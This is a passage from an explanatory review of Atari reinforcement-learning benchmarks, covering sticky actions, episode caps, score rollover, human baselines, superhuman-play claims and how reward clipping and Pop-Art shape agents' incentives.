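With sticky actions, the Brute lost more than 95% of its score in Asterix and about 90% in Space Invaders, even though it had also trained with them. DQN's scores hardly changed. A late action can change the screen image, and the Brute then treats the game as a new history for which it has no data. It soon leaves the part of the tree it has learned and goes back to random moves.

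Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute's score fell substantially. This slightly understates the losses of the third method they tested, a version of Sarsa(λ), whose score fell by nearly a fifth in both Asterix (4,173 to 3,411) and Space Invaders (723 to 583). These losses are still small compared with the Brute's.

### Other ways to add variation

Researchers had already tried several other ways to discourage memorisation, which differ in how much they leave for an agent to exploit.

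| Method | What changes | What an agent can still exploit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle start | The game begins with a random number of idle actions | Everything after the start is deterministic | No effect in some games, such as Freeway |
| Human start | The game begins from a random point in a person's game | Everything after the start is deterministic | Scores from different starting points are not comparable |
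| Random actions | A random action occasionally replaces the agent's choice | Short, exact sequences, if random actions are rare | One wrong move can kill a careful player |
| Random frame skip | Each action lasts a random number of frames | Every new action takes effect at once | The agent can't react while an action lasts |
| Sticky actions | The previous action sometimes repeats | Sequences that tolerate small delays, or that use a single action | May make some games harder |

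After DQN, researchers usually started each game with between 0 and 30 idle actions, which gives at most 31 different openings. An agent that can tell which opening it is in needs to memorise only 31 games, and Machado and colleagues report that methods like the Brute still do well. An exploit that depends on exact timing, such as the Q*bert bug, can also still work.

Hausknecht and Stone tested a much longer idle start, of up to 499 actions. They compared an agent they knew memorised moves with one that had evolved in games with a few random actions. The idle starts changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But they also lowered the other agent's scores considerably, which the researchers took as a sign that the method was too harsh. That agent may have done worse because it had no practice with unfamiliar starts.

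Replacing just 0.5% of actions with random ones drastically reduced the memorising agent's scores. Over thousands of frames, even this small rate produces enough errors to derail a whole memorised game. A short trick that needs 20 exact presses in a row would still go through about 90% of the time, but it would almost always fail under sticky actions.

Of the methods Hausknecht and Stone tried, randomly repeating the previous action came closest to what they wanted. It lowered the memorising agent's performance as much as random actions did and had very little effect on the other agent's. Machado and colleagues later adopted the same idea as sticky actions. Hausknecht and Stone suggested that two-player games might eventually be better, because the opponent would supply the variation.

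Another option is to run the game in real time, as OpenAI's Universe did, so that small communication delays add variation. But the results then depend on the computer, and a fast enough connection makes the game deterministic again.

### Is it fair to train without randomness?

Sticky actions can apply during training, testing or both. Go-Explore made this choice controversial in 2018, when its developers at Uber announced record scores in Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore encounters randomness only in its second stage.

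Irpan criticised the announcement in a blog post written before the full paper came out. He complained that Uber had tested its agents only with idle starts, but compared them with an earlier method that had also faced sticky actions. Irpan thought retraining and retesting the networks would easily fix this. He saw the use of saved states during training as a more serious problem, because the methods in the comparison didn't have that advantage.

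Uber argued, in a defence Irpan quotes, that researchers can solve a problem first and make the solution robust afterwards. Nearly all simulators can be made deterministic and return to a saved state, so determinism "can be made an ally". On this view, researchers have no reason to give up a useful feature of their software if the finished agent works without it.

Irpan doubted that the second step would always work, and gave the example of an archery game with two targets. One has a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and the other a wide bullseye worth 50. In still air, a search program can find the exact movements that hit the tiny bullseye every time, so it chooses that target. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a strong wind even a good archer hits the tiny bullseye in 20% of attempts and the wide one in 90%. The tiny target then yields 20 points per shot on average, and the wide one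 45. A network that learns from the still-air solution would start by practising the shot that scores less in the wind.

The second step did work in Montezuma's Revenge. The networks still scored well with added randomness, so their routes can't have depended entirely on exact timing. Backward training also lets a network depart from its route when doing so raises its score, though it is better at finding small improvements than at switching to a different target. Irpan's objection therefore holds for problems where the best solution changes when noise is added, even if this game isn't one of them.

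The two sides also disagree about what the benchmark is for. In Irpan's view, people accept almost any means of winning at chess because winning is the goal, but researchers using Atari games withhold information that would make the games easier, to find methods that also work where that information doesn't exist. On this view, a method that needs saved states has solved a different problem, however high its score.

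Toromanoff and colleagues took a similar position and required the same randomness in training and testing, which they considered closer to realistic tasks. They report that Go-Explore's developers instead wanted separate benchmarks with and without randomness in training. Separate benchmarks would help assess both finished networks and training methods. A score under sticky actions is good evidence of what a finished network can do, but it allows a fair comparison of training methods only when they all had the same access to the game.

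### How much the test conditions matter

Many well-known results came from games without sticky actions. *Dopamine* lists the published settings of four related agents, DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN, and none of them used sticky actions.

Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow again under the stricter rules Machado's team had recommended. They added sticky actions, withheld the signal for a lost life and made all 18 actions available in every game. They measured each score on a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%. Rainbow's median fell from the originally published 4.20% to 2.61%, and its mean from 24.10% to 17.09%.

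The median fell by about 1.6 percentage points, nearly as much as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both trained under the same rules. A researcher who compared a new agent with an old one under different rules could therefore mistake the effect of the rules for an improvement nearly as large as Rainbow's over DQN.

The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from sticky actions, because all three changes were made at once. The two papers also reported scores differently. The original paper used results from the best network found during training, which tends to overstate an agent's performance, while Toromanoff and colleagues averaged scores over 100 consecutive training episodes. They also had only one training run for most games.

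*Dopamine* gives a cleaner comparison because it tests agents with and without sticky actions and keeps the other settings the same. Sticky actions usually lowered scores for both DQN and Rainbow, though Rainbow seemed to improve in Space Invaders. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN with or without them. A lower score doesn't prove that either agent had been memorising moves, since delayed actions can also make a game harder for an agent that reacts to the screen.

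### Are sticky actions enough?

Sticky actions don't affect some open-loop policies. Hausknecht and Stone noted in 2015 that if an agent only ever presses one button, repeating its last action changes nothing. This is a serious gap in Freeway. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) reports that pressing up on every frame earns about 65% of the best possible reward, and that between 17% and 25% of normally trained networks got stuck on that policy.

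Norton also tested more directly whether agents use the screen, by switching off the neurons that were active during play and checking whether the score changed. The scores of some Freeway agents did not change. These agents pressed up regardless of those neurons' output, and no amount of stickiness would have exposed them.

An agent that fails under sticky actions has not necessarily memorised a sequence of button presses. Norton trained three Breakout agents without randomness, using networks whose image-processing layers kept their random starting values. The agents averaged 221, 351 and 303 points when tested in the same conditions, but 130, 26 and 26 with sticky actions.

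These agents did depend on their view of the game, since switching off the active neurons cut their scores to about 2. Norton thinks they had adjusted their play to a game that always responded at once. They may also have used the picture as a cue for the next memorised move, as Hausknecht's networks used noise. The test doesn't show which explanation is right.

The results also cast some doubt on whether sticky actions leave the games' difficulty unchanged, as Machado and colleagues intended. Norton's unusual networks failed to learn Breakout when they trained with 25% stickiness from the start, but reached 49 to 63 points when Norton raised it gradually. In Pong, the agents used one to three neurons in a key layer without randomness, and five to eleven after training with gradually increasing stickiness. Norton takes this as a sign that sticky actions make the task more complex. But the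 evidence comes from a handful of runs, and a Breakout network that trained all its layers with sticky actions still scored 298.

Sticky actions also don't stop agents from exploiting scoring rules. Toromanoff and colleagues used them in all their experiments, including those in which agents kept collecting the same bonus in Bank Heist. An agent can repeat a loop like this without perfect timing if it can adjust its actions as it goes.

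*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends sticky actions, especially combined with idle starts, as a defence against trivial open-loop play, but acknowledges that they can change a game's difficulty. *STORI* (2025) goes further and modifies Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and Bank Heist so that researchers can control several types of randomness separately.

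Deterministic results are still common. The popular Atari 100k test limits each agent to 100,000 steps of practice, or about two hours of play. In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, the game programmer John Carmack calls sticky actions important for preventing exploitation of the simulator, but says the Atari 100k results are "unfortunately" for deterministic actions. Norton's 2026 experiments use both settings, sometimes for the same game, so readers have to check the stickiness before comparing scores.

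Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, built a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. Amii's page for his talk, *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), summarises his complaint that researchers have grown too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations, where the game waits for the agent to act. The robot's total delay was close to a person's reaction time, many times longer than the few milliseconds that sticky actions add on average.

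Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, the slides for the talk, reports that the best agents from simulation perform poorly when they face such a delay. Simply training them with a matching delay would not be a robust enough fix. The slides propose a new benchmark of perhaps eight games, with sticky actions and all 18 actions available, and possibly with a control delay and the games running in real time.

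## How high can a score run, and what do claims of superhuman Atari play mean?

The length of a game can affect a score even more than sticky actions do. A competent agent can play some Atari games for as long as the researchers let it, so its score depends mainly on the episode cap. Very high scores can exceed what the software can count. Claims that an agent plays better than people depend on which people the researchers chose for comparison and how long those people played.

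### Games that a good agent never loses

In Atlantis, the player defends a city by shooting at passing ships. Trained agents never lose, so their scores rise roughly in proportion to playing time. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that most papers at the time capped games at 30 minutes, which gives an agent about six times the score it would get under the five-minute cap that Machado's team used in 2017. The same applies to the racing game Enduro.

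The table shows the total score an agent would reach under different caps if it scored at a steady rate. SABER is a testing protocol that Toromanoff's team proposed.

| Cap | Frames | Game time | Score compared with a five-minute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machado and colleagues | 18,000 | 5 minutes | 1 |
| Hausknecht and colleagues | 50,000 | 14 minutes | 2.8 |
| Most papers of the late 2010s | 108,000 | 30 minutes | 6 |
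| OpenAI Gym default | 400,000 | 111 minutes | 22 |
| SABER | 21,600,000 | 100 hours | 1,200 |

Once several agents can survive until the cap, their scores no longer show which is better. Toromanoff and colleagues found that three well-known agents had almost the same published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball, and attributed the remaining differences to minor variations. Later results look similar. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* reports that Agent57 averaged 1,508,120 points in Atlantis after 90 billion frames of training, while MEME averaged 1,535,634 after 200 million. Agent57 trained on 450 times as many frames, but the two scores differ by less than 2%.

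Differences in the cap may also have led to reporting errors. The highest published Atlantis score that Toromanoff's team found was 2,311,815, from the 2017 paper that introduced PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. They call this score "almost certainly wrong" because it seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes. Agent57's later result supports them. According to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, Agent57 played with a 30-minute cap, and at its rate of scoring, 2,311,815 points would take about 46 minutes. The PPO agent may have played for longer, since PPO came from OpenAI, whose Gym toolkit allows 111 minutes by default, but this is a guess.

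The paper on C51, a relative of DQN, made the same mistake. Its authors added an erratum in a later version.

### When a score passes one million

Some games store only six digits of the score, so it jumps back to zero at one million. This is called score rollover. Suppose a player has 999,900 points and earns 200 more. The game then shows 100, so the ALE works out the reward as

reward = 100 − 999,900 = −999,800

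The correct reward is 200, so the agent has lost exactly a million points for playing well.

Toromanoff and colleagues found that the score in Asterix rolls over to zero at a million. Their first Rainbow agent's reported scores climbed to a million, then collapsed to seemingly random values between zero and a million, because the agent was playing almost perfectly and passing a million several times before it died. If it earned 2,050,000 points, the ALE reported 50,000, so a weaker agent that always died at 900,000 would have looked much better.

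The researchers saw the same pattern in the published Asterix results of Rainbow and Ape-X, another agent descended from DQN. They also found rollovers in Video Pinball and Defender. For other games, they suggest treating any reward below −1,000 as a probable rollover and ignoring it, because they found no genuine reward that low in any game they tested.

That threshold could cause trouble in Skiing, where the player races downhill through gates. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) explains that Skiing gives its reward only at the end, in proportion to the time taken, with five seconds added for each missed gate. Random play scores about −16,000. If most of that comes as a single reward, a filter set at −1,000 would delete the penalty for skiing badly. A threshold close to −1,000,000 would be safer.

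Rollover may affect more games than these. *First return, then explore* lists the highest score that Go-Explore's search found in each of 55 games. In eight of them, the score is between 996,220 and 999,999: Asterix, BattleZone, Chopper Command, Frostbite, Q\*bert, Road Runner, Video Pinball and Yars' Revenge. So many scores are unlikely to fall just below a million by chance. The search records the highest score at the end of a game, so if passing a million makes the score drop by a million, the best route stops just short. Some of these games may instead stop counting at their maximum, so the scores alone do not prove that all eight roll over.

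Human players can have their rollovers counted. The records that Toromanoff's team collected include 2,400,000 points in Q\*bert, 15,000,105 in Yars' Revenge and 89,218,328 in Video Pinball. An agent that loses a million points at every rollover can never score more than about 1.1% of the way from random play to the record in Video Pinball.

The Go-Explore team ran into this limit when comparing its agents with a human record of 1.2 million points in Montezuma's Revenge. With the team's patched ALE, the version of Go-Explore that knew the agent's position averaged 1,731,645 points. Without the patch, a game with that score would have counted as about 730,000.

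This score was still limited by Gym's default cap of 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, which the researchers had kept. When they removed the cap, one agent frequently scored more than 40 million in about 58 hours of game time. With a shorter cap, the agents would not have beaten the human record. At the rate they scored over 111 minutes, they would have had only about 470,000 points after 30 minutes. They could beat the record partly because Gym's default cap was longer than the one in most papers.

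### Games that hang

With the cap removed, BattleZone consistently got stuck, and Yars' Revenge did so less often. Toromanoff and colleagues attribute this to a bug in the emulator. Once a game was stuck, even 20 hours of random actions earned no reward and did not end it.

When a game hangs, the episode doesn't end on its own, and the agent fills its memory with useless experience. This doesn't inflate the score, but Toromanoff's team say a single hang can spoil a whole training run. A 30-minute cap hides the bug because it ends the episode anyway. The team found the hangs by chance and thought other games probably had them too.

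Some games also wait for the player to press a particular button before they start or after each lost life. In Breakout, for example, an agent that hasn't learned to press fire can stand still for a long time. This looks much like a hang if you see only the score, but the wait is part of the game, and the researchers expect a general agent to learn which button to press.

### The SABER protocol

Toromanoff and colleagues designed SABER to deal with these problems and to make agents comparable with the best human players. It keeps the stricter rules that Machado's team had recommended, including sticky actions, and changes how episodes end:

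1. An episode can last up to 100 hours, which in practice means no cap.
2. It ends early if the agent goes five minutes without a reward.
3. The same rules apply in training and testing.
4. Researchers report the average score over 100 consecutive training episodes, after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames.
5. They compare it with the human world record for each game.

The second rule deals with hangs. It also serves the cap's original purpose, which was to end the few games where an agent might do nothing forever. In Tennis, for instance, an untrained agent loses far more points than it wins, so it can learn never to serve. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that a cap does not prevent this behaviour and makes scores in every other game harder to interpret.

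They tested Rainbow and their extension of it, Rainbow-IQN, with three time limits, again on a scale where random play is 0% and the human record is 100%.

| Agent and time limit | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| Rainbow, 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| Rainbow, no limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN, 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
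| Rainbow-IQN, 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| Rainbow-IQN, no limit | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

Rainbow-IQN beat the human record in four of 58 games, but its median score was only 3.13%. The time limit hardly affected the median, because in most games the agent died long before it ran out of time. In River Raid, for example, agents die quickly because they do not learn that fuel is worth collecting. Shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while collecting it lets the player fly for longer.

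The mean rose much more, because the agent could play a few games indefinitely. Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, so Toromanoff and colleagues listed its scores in these games as infinite. To calculate the mean, they counted each infinite score as 200% of the record. Rainbow-IQN beat the record in four games, including these three, which contribute about 10 of the 30.89 percentage points in its mean.

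Such games also make it impossible to follow SABER's reporting rule exactly. A 100-hour episode takes 21.6 million frames, so an agent with 200 million frames of training can finish only nine of the 100 episodes needed for the average.

### One score on two scales

Most papers use a more modest comparison than the world record. The human-normalised score is

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

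The human score usually comes from a games tester hired for the 2015 version of DQN. Toromanoff and colleagues use the same formula but replace the tester's score with the world record.

In Space Invaders, random play scores 136, the tester scored 1,669 and the record is 621,535. Rainbow-IQN averaged 7,385 points. On the usual scale, that is

(7,385 − 136) ÷ (1,669 − 136) = 4.73, or 473%

and on the record scale

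(7,385 − 136) ÷ (621,535 − 136) = 0.012, or 1.2%

A paper could truthfully report either that this agent plays almost five times as well as a human or that it is still far below human play. The table adds two more examples. Agent57's score comes from *First return, then explore*.

| Game and agent | Score | Usual scale | Record scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, Rainbow-IQN | 7,385 | 473% | 1.2% |
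| Ms. Pac-Man, Rainbow-IQN | 6,091 | 87% | 2.0% |
| Skiing, Agent57 | −4,203 | 101% | 93% |

In Skiing, Agent57 barely beat the tester but came close to the record. A score above 100% on the usual scale is therefore a poor measure of how much room is left for improvement.

Toromanoff and colleagues put the human records on the usual human-normalised scale and got a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. The original Rainbow had a median of roughly 200% and a mean of 800%. The median is the more useful comparison because one game, Video Pinball, accounts for most of the records' mean. It contributes about 85% of the combined normalised total for the 54 games that have all the necessary scores in the published table. In Video Pinball, random play scores 15,721 and the tester scored 17,668, so the normalised score divides by a gap of less than 2,000 points, and the record of 89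 million becomes about 4,600,000%.

Agents' mean scores have the same weakness. In Atlantis, the human tester beat random play by only 6,840 points, so MEME's best average there, 1,669,226, gives a human-normalized score of about 24,000%. That one game adds more than 400 percentage points to MEME's mean over 57 games. An agent can therefore have a very high mean mostly because it survives until the cap in a handful of games where the tester did badly.

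### Who is the human?

Papers describe the same human scores differently. *First return, then explore* calls them the human average, while Toromanoff and colleagues call them a beginner baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) calls them an expert baseline because they came from professional testers.

Each description is partly right, because the tester was an experienced player but a beginner at each particular game. The tester played games for a living but had only about two hours to practise each one. According to the DQN paper, the tester then played about 20 episodes of each game, each lasting at most five minutes.

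The five-minute limit also makes many comparisons unfair, because an agent that plays for 30 minutes has six times as long to collect points as the tester had. In games that the tester could have kept playing, part of an agent's advantage comes from this extra time. Extra time cannot fully explain the high scores in Atlantis, where the tester barely did better than random play.

### Claims of superhuman play since 2019

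In 2020, Badia and colleagues at DeepMind announced that Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 games of the usual test set. Two earlier agents, MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan ahead, and R2D2, which has a form of memory, had beaten the benchmark in 51 and 52 games respectively. Both often failed to learn anything useful in the remaining games.

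Agent57 trains 32 policies that differ in how much they explore and in their discount factors, which range from 0.99 to 0.9999. A separate program tracks which policies score best and chooses among them. This helps in games with very different demands, such as Skiing and Montezuma's Revenge.

Badia and colleagues focused on the games where agents do worst. Their preferred measure counts any score above the tester's as 100%, so an agent cannot make up for failing at one game by excelling at another. They acknowledged that the baseline may underestimate what people can do, but considered it a sign of "reasonable performance". That description fits Agent57, which was competent at every game but not necessarily better than a good human player.

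Go-Explore's developers claimed the same milestone at about the same time. Their search found sequences of moves that beat the average human score in all 55 games they tried, though they trained networks to cope with randomness in only 11. Those networks did better than Agent57 in seven of the 11 games, even though, as the developers noted, they played with sticky actions and Agent57 did not.

*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* objects that Agent57's full training took 52.7 years of game time, longer than the console had existed. It argues that a superhuman agent should learn as efficiently as people do, and suggests limiting training to 200 million frames, or about 38 days of game time.

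*GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) kept to that limit. Its method adjusts which policies collect the training data, favouring those whose experience is most useful. It beat 22 human world records, with a mean human-normalised score of 9,621% and a median of 1,146%. This gap suggests that a few very high scores inflate the mean. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) raised the number of records to 24 with a method called LBC, which combines several learned policies into one. LBC used up to a billion frames.

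LBC broke far more records than Rainbow-IQN's four, but it still did not beat the best human in 33 of the 57 games. A 30-minute cap on play can also put a record out of reach. The Atlantis record is 10,604,840 points, which would take about three and a half hours at Agent57's rate of scoring. No agent scoring at that rate could beat the record under the cap, although Rainbow-IQN could play Atlantis for 100 hours without losing.

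### How an average can exceed the record

Two papers disagree on whether agents have overtaken the best human players. On the record scale, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* gives Agent57 a mean of 126% and the best version of GDI a mean of 154%. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that no agent had reached 80% of the human records on average, and gives LBC, the 2023 method, a mean of 76.67%.

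The difference comes from how each calculation treats very high scores. In Assault, where the human record is 8,647, Agent57 averaged 49,198 points after 90 billion frames, or about 585% on the record scale. A plain mean includes the full 585%, which can offset several games where the agent is far behind. SABER caps each game at 200%, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* uses the same cap.

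Suppose an agent scores 585% in one game and 10% in each of three others. Its plain mean is about 154%, its SABER mean is 57.5% and its median is 10%. It has beaten one of the four records. The number of records beaten is easier to interpret than either mean when judging a general claim of superhuman play.

Agent57 averaged 252,890 points in Alien, just above the record of 251,916, but with a spread of 31,085. The spread is so much larger than the margin that it is unclear whether Agent57 would beat the record again if the researchers repeated the experiment.

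### Where Atari agents stand in 2025 and 2026

Recent research often tests agents after much less practice, and their scores are lower. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) introduced TWISTER, an agent that had a mean human-normalised score of 162% over the 26 games of the Atari 100k test, after two hours of practice in each. The paper describes this as a record for agents that learn a model of the game but don't search ahead. TWISTER's median score was only 77%, so in the typical game it did worse than the human tester, who had practised for about as long.

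An agent's scores can also vary widely between games. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that an agent called PDF scored 833% in Boxing and 315% in Assault, but 2% in Beam Rider and about 1% in Asteroids. A claim of superhuman play should therefore name the agent, the games and the amount of training. These figures do not show that agents have become worse since Agent57, because the agents differ in their training and purpose.

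Researchers still use the 2015 tester's scores. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses them as fixed references, listing 30.5 points for the tester and 1.7 for random play in Breakout. Keeping the same numbers makes new results comparable with old ones, even if the numbers are a poor guide to human ability. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports both the usual score and how much an agent's performance changes in modified versions of a game. The second measure tests whether a high-scoring agent still plays well when the game changes, which no human baseline can show.

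### Are world records a better baseline?

World records show what people can achieve, but some have turned out to be unreliable. In January 2018, Twin Galaxies, an organisation that keeps video game records, removed all of Todd Rogers's scores and banned him. The scores included a time of 5.51 seconds in the racing game Dragster, which had stood since 1982. Eric Koziel had analysed the game's program and found no way to finish in less than 5.57 seconds.

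Dragster is not one of the games in SABER, and Toromanoff's team took their records from the Twin Galaxies website in July 2019, after the Dragster record was removed. But that impossible record stood for more than 35 years. If another false record remains on the list, an agent could play better than any human ever has and still appear worse than the best human player.

Some records also measure something slightly different from an agent's score. For a few games, Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate the record score from other information, such as the distance driven in Enduro. In Pitfall, their record is 114,000, but *First return, then explore* gives the highest achievable score as 112,000. The difference is probably the 2,000 points that players start with, which appear on the screen but are not a reward for anything the agent does. If so, a perfect agent would get only about 98%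 on the record scale.

More generally, people set many of these records over several hours, and in a game that a good player can continue indefinitely, the final score depends on when they get tired, make a mistake or decide to stop. An agent does not get tired, so when Rainbow-IQN beats the Atlantis record by playing for 100 hours, the result shows that it can play reliably, but not that it scores faster than the human record holder.

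### The case for keeping a cap

Toromanoff and colleagues want to remove the cap on playing time because human players had no such limit. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* instead recommends a 30-minute cap, so that an agent has to score quickly as well as survive. It also cites the endless circling in Kangaroo, which SABER's five-minute rule would not stop.

The two rules favour different agents. Suppose one agent earns 10,000 points a minute but dies after 40 minutes, and another earns 2,000 a minute and never dies. With a 30-minute cap, the first scores 300,000 and the second 60,000. With a 100-hour cap, the first scores 400,000 and the second 12 million. Both results are valid, but the 30-minute cap mainly measures how fast an agent scores, and the 100-hour cap how long it survives.

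A cap also saves a lot of computing time and keeps a few endless games from producing infinite scores. However, it makes comparisons with world records unfair to agents, while the usual 30-minute cap gives agents an unfair advantage over the 2015 human tester, who was limited to five minutes. Toromanoff's team recorded their agents' scores at five minutes, at 30 minutes and without a limit, so readers can see how much each result depends on time.

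## What happens to an agent's incentives when rewards are clipped or rescaled?

Researchers publish scores in the games' own points, but many Atari agents never train on those points. DQN and all its variants up to 2016 learned from clipped rewards, which count every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. An agent trained this way can earn more reward by passing up points that a person would go for.

### Why DQN clipped its rewards

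Atari games differ enormously in how many points they give. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* that high scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. Individual rewards average 1 in some games and over 1,000 in others, according to *First return, then explore*.

Mnih and colleagues wanted the same settings to work for every game, including the learning rate, which controls how far the network's weights move in response to an error. Large rewards produce large errors. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that updates to the last layer's weights grow in proportion to the size of the values the network has to predict, while updates to the earlier layers grow with the square of that size. If one game's points are 1,000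 times as large as another's, its updates to the earlier layers are about a million times as large. A learning rate low enough for the first game would leave the network almost unchanged in the second.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also measured the updates in 57 games. Without clipping, the typical size of an update varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude. Clipping reduced this range to almost four.

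Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance, because the agent can no longer tell a large reward from a small one. It therefore maximises how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time.

### How clipping can reverse a ranking

Suppose that, in an invented maze game, an agent can spend a minute in one of two ways. It can collect 30 coins worth 10 points each, or hunt down two monsters worth 500 each. Ignoring discounting, the totals are

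collecting: 30 × 10 = 300 points, or 30 × 1 = 30 after clipping
hunting: 2 × 500 = 1,000 points, or 2 × 1 = 2 after clipping

Hunting earns more than three times as many points as collecting, but after clipping, collecting gives the agent 15 times as much reward. More training would only make the agent better at collecting. It would switch to hunting only if it could catch at least 31 monsters a minute.

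### Why agents avoid strikes in Bowling

Toromanoff and colleagues report that their agent learned to avoid strikes (all ten pins with the first ball) and spares (all ten with two balls) in Bowling. They explain that ten strikes in a row would lead to a single reward of 300, which clipping cuts to 1, so the agent gets more reward by knocking the pins over one by one.

The game's scoring doesn't quite fit this explanation. According to the Farama Foundation's *Bowling* page, a game has ten frames with two tries in each, so a player can't knock down ten pins one at a time. The page gives 300 as the score for twelve strikes. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which describes an agent trained by human feedback, gives a maximum of 270 because the Atari game allows no extra balls after the tenth frame. Both figures are totals for a whole game. In ordinary bowling, a strike scores ten plus the pins from the next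 two balls, so no frame is worth more than 30.

The timing of the points is a better explanation. According to *FRESH* (2020), another paper on human feedback, a player who knocks down all the pins gets no reward until the end of the next turn, when the points are added to that turn's own. Clipping then counts the two rewards as one.

In a bowling game, a player who knocks down seven pins in each of ten frames gets ten rewards of 7, for a total of 70 points. A player who alternates strikes with seven-pin frames scores 120 points but gets only five rewards, because the 17 points for each strike (10 + 7) arrive together with the 7 from the next frame as a single reward of 24. If each reward is clipped to 1, the first player's total is 10 and the second's is 5.

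If *FRESH* is right about the timing, Toromanoff and colleagues are right that clipping makes strikes and spares a bad choice, though the figure of 300 is wrong. An unbroken run of strikes would lose the agent less reward, because each new frame would add the points from an earlier one. But an agent has to bowl isolated strikes before it can learn to string them together.

*Observe and Look Further* gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw. If rewards are clipped, hitting one pin gives the same reward as hitting all ten, so the agent has no reason to hit more than one.

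Published scores fit this explanation. A player who never bowls a strike or spare can score at most 90, which is nine pins in each of ten frames.

| Agent | Rewards in training | Average score in Bowling |
|---|---|---|
| Ape-X | Clipped | 17.6 |
| Rainbow | Clipped | 30.0 |
| Double DQN, a refinement of DQN | Clipped | 68.1 |
| DQfD, which learns from human demonstrations | Logarithmic | 97.0 |
| Double DQN with Pop-Art | Unclipped | 102.1 |
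| Ape-X DQfD, which also uses demonstrations | Unclipped | 216.3 |

The three clipped agents all average less than 90, while the other three average more than 90, so they must have bowled some strikes or spares. Ape-X hit fewer than two pins per frame and did worse than random play, which scored 23.1 in one set of tests and 35.2 in another. The human tester scored about 161.

Only the two versions of Double DQN can be compared fairly directly, and the gain between them is 34 points. Ape-X DQfD scored much higher, but partly because it used demonstrations and a discount factor of 0.999 instead of the usual 0.99.

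### An evolution strategy without clipping

The evolution strategy that found the Q\*bert bug in 2018 trained on unclipped scores. In Space Invaders, a bonus ship occasionally crosses the top of the screen, and the best agent hit it every time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute this to the unclipped rewards, but add that agents sometimes pursued large rewards at the expense of the game's main objective.

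They report no results for a clipped version of the same agent, so this explanation is plausible but untested. The bonus ships also seem to have made little difference to the total score. The best of the three runs averaged 2,186 points, while the same team's reimplementation of OpenAI's evolution strategy reached 2,327. Double DQN scored 2,526 with clipping and 2,590 without it.

### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues designed Pop-Art to make clipping unnecessary. It rescales the numbers that the network has to predict, using a running average and a running measure of their spread. For each new target Y (the reward plus the discounted value of the next screen), it computes

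μ = (1 − β) × old μ + β × Y
ν = (1 − β) × old ν + β × Y²
σ = √(ν − μ²)
normalised target = (Y − μ) ÷ σ

where β sets how fast the averages adapt. With β at 0.0001, the normalised target always lies between −100 and 100, however large the reward.

Changing μ and σ would normally also change every estimate the network has already learned. If μ is 0 and σ is 10, an output of 2 means 20 points. If σ then rises to 50 and μ to 20, the same output would mean 120. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer's weights w and its constant term b at the same moment:

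new w = (old σ ÷ new σ) × old w
new b = (old σ × old b + old μ − new μ) ÷ new σ

The output for that screen changes from 2 to 0, which still means 20 points. The name Pop-Art stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

The effect on behaviour was clearest in Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points and van Hasselt and colleagues give a pellet's value as 25. With clipped rewards, the Double DQN agent gained no more from eating a ghost than from eating a pellet. With Pop-Art it learned to hunt ghosts, and its score rose from 2,711 to 4,964, still below the human tester's 6,952.

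The Pop-Art version did at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in human-normalised score was 0.4 percentage points, but the mean was 34 because Pop-Art led to much higher scores in a few games. The score rose from 5,409 to 49,066 in Centipede, but in Star Gunner it fell from 60,142 to 589, slightly below random play.

In Time Pilot, an agent did worse by pursuing large rewards. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This safer strategy scored 8,339, compared with 4,870 for the Pop-Art agent. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents consider only the next dozen or so seconds. The Pop-Art agent therefore gave little weight to what would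 happen after it reached the next level, even though it had accurate information about the size of each reward.

Other researchers have used simpler ways to keep rewards in proportion. *RUDDER* (2018), which deals with delayed rewards, divides each reward by the largest one so far. *First return, then explore* multiplies all the rewards in a game by one number, chosen from the routes that Go-Explore has already found:

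multiplier = C ÷ μ_V

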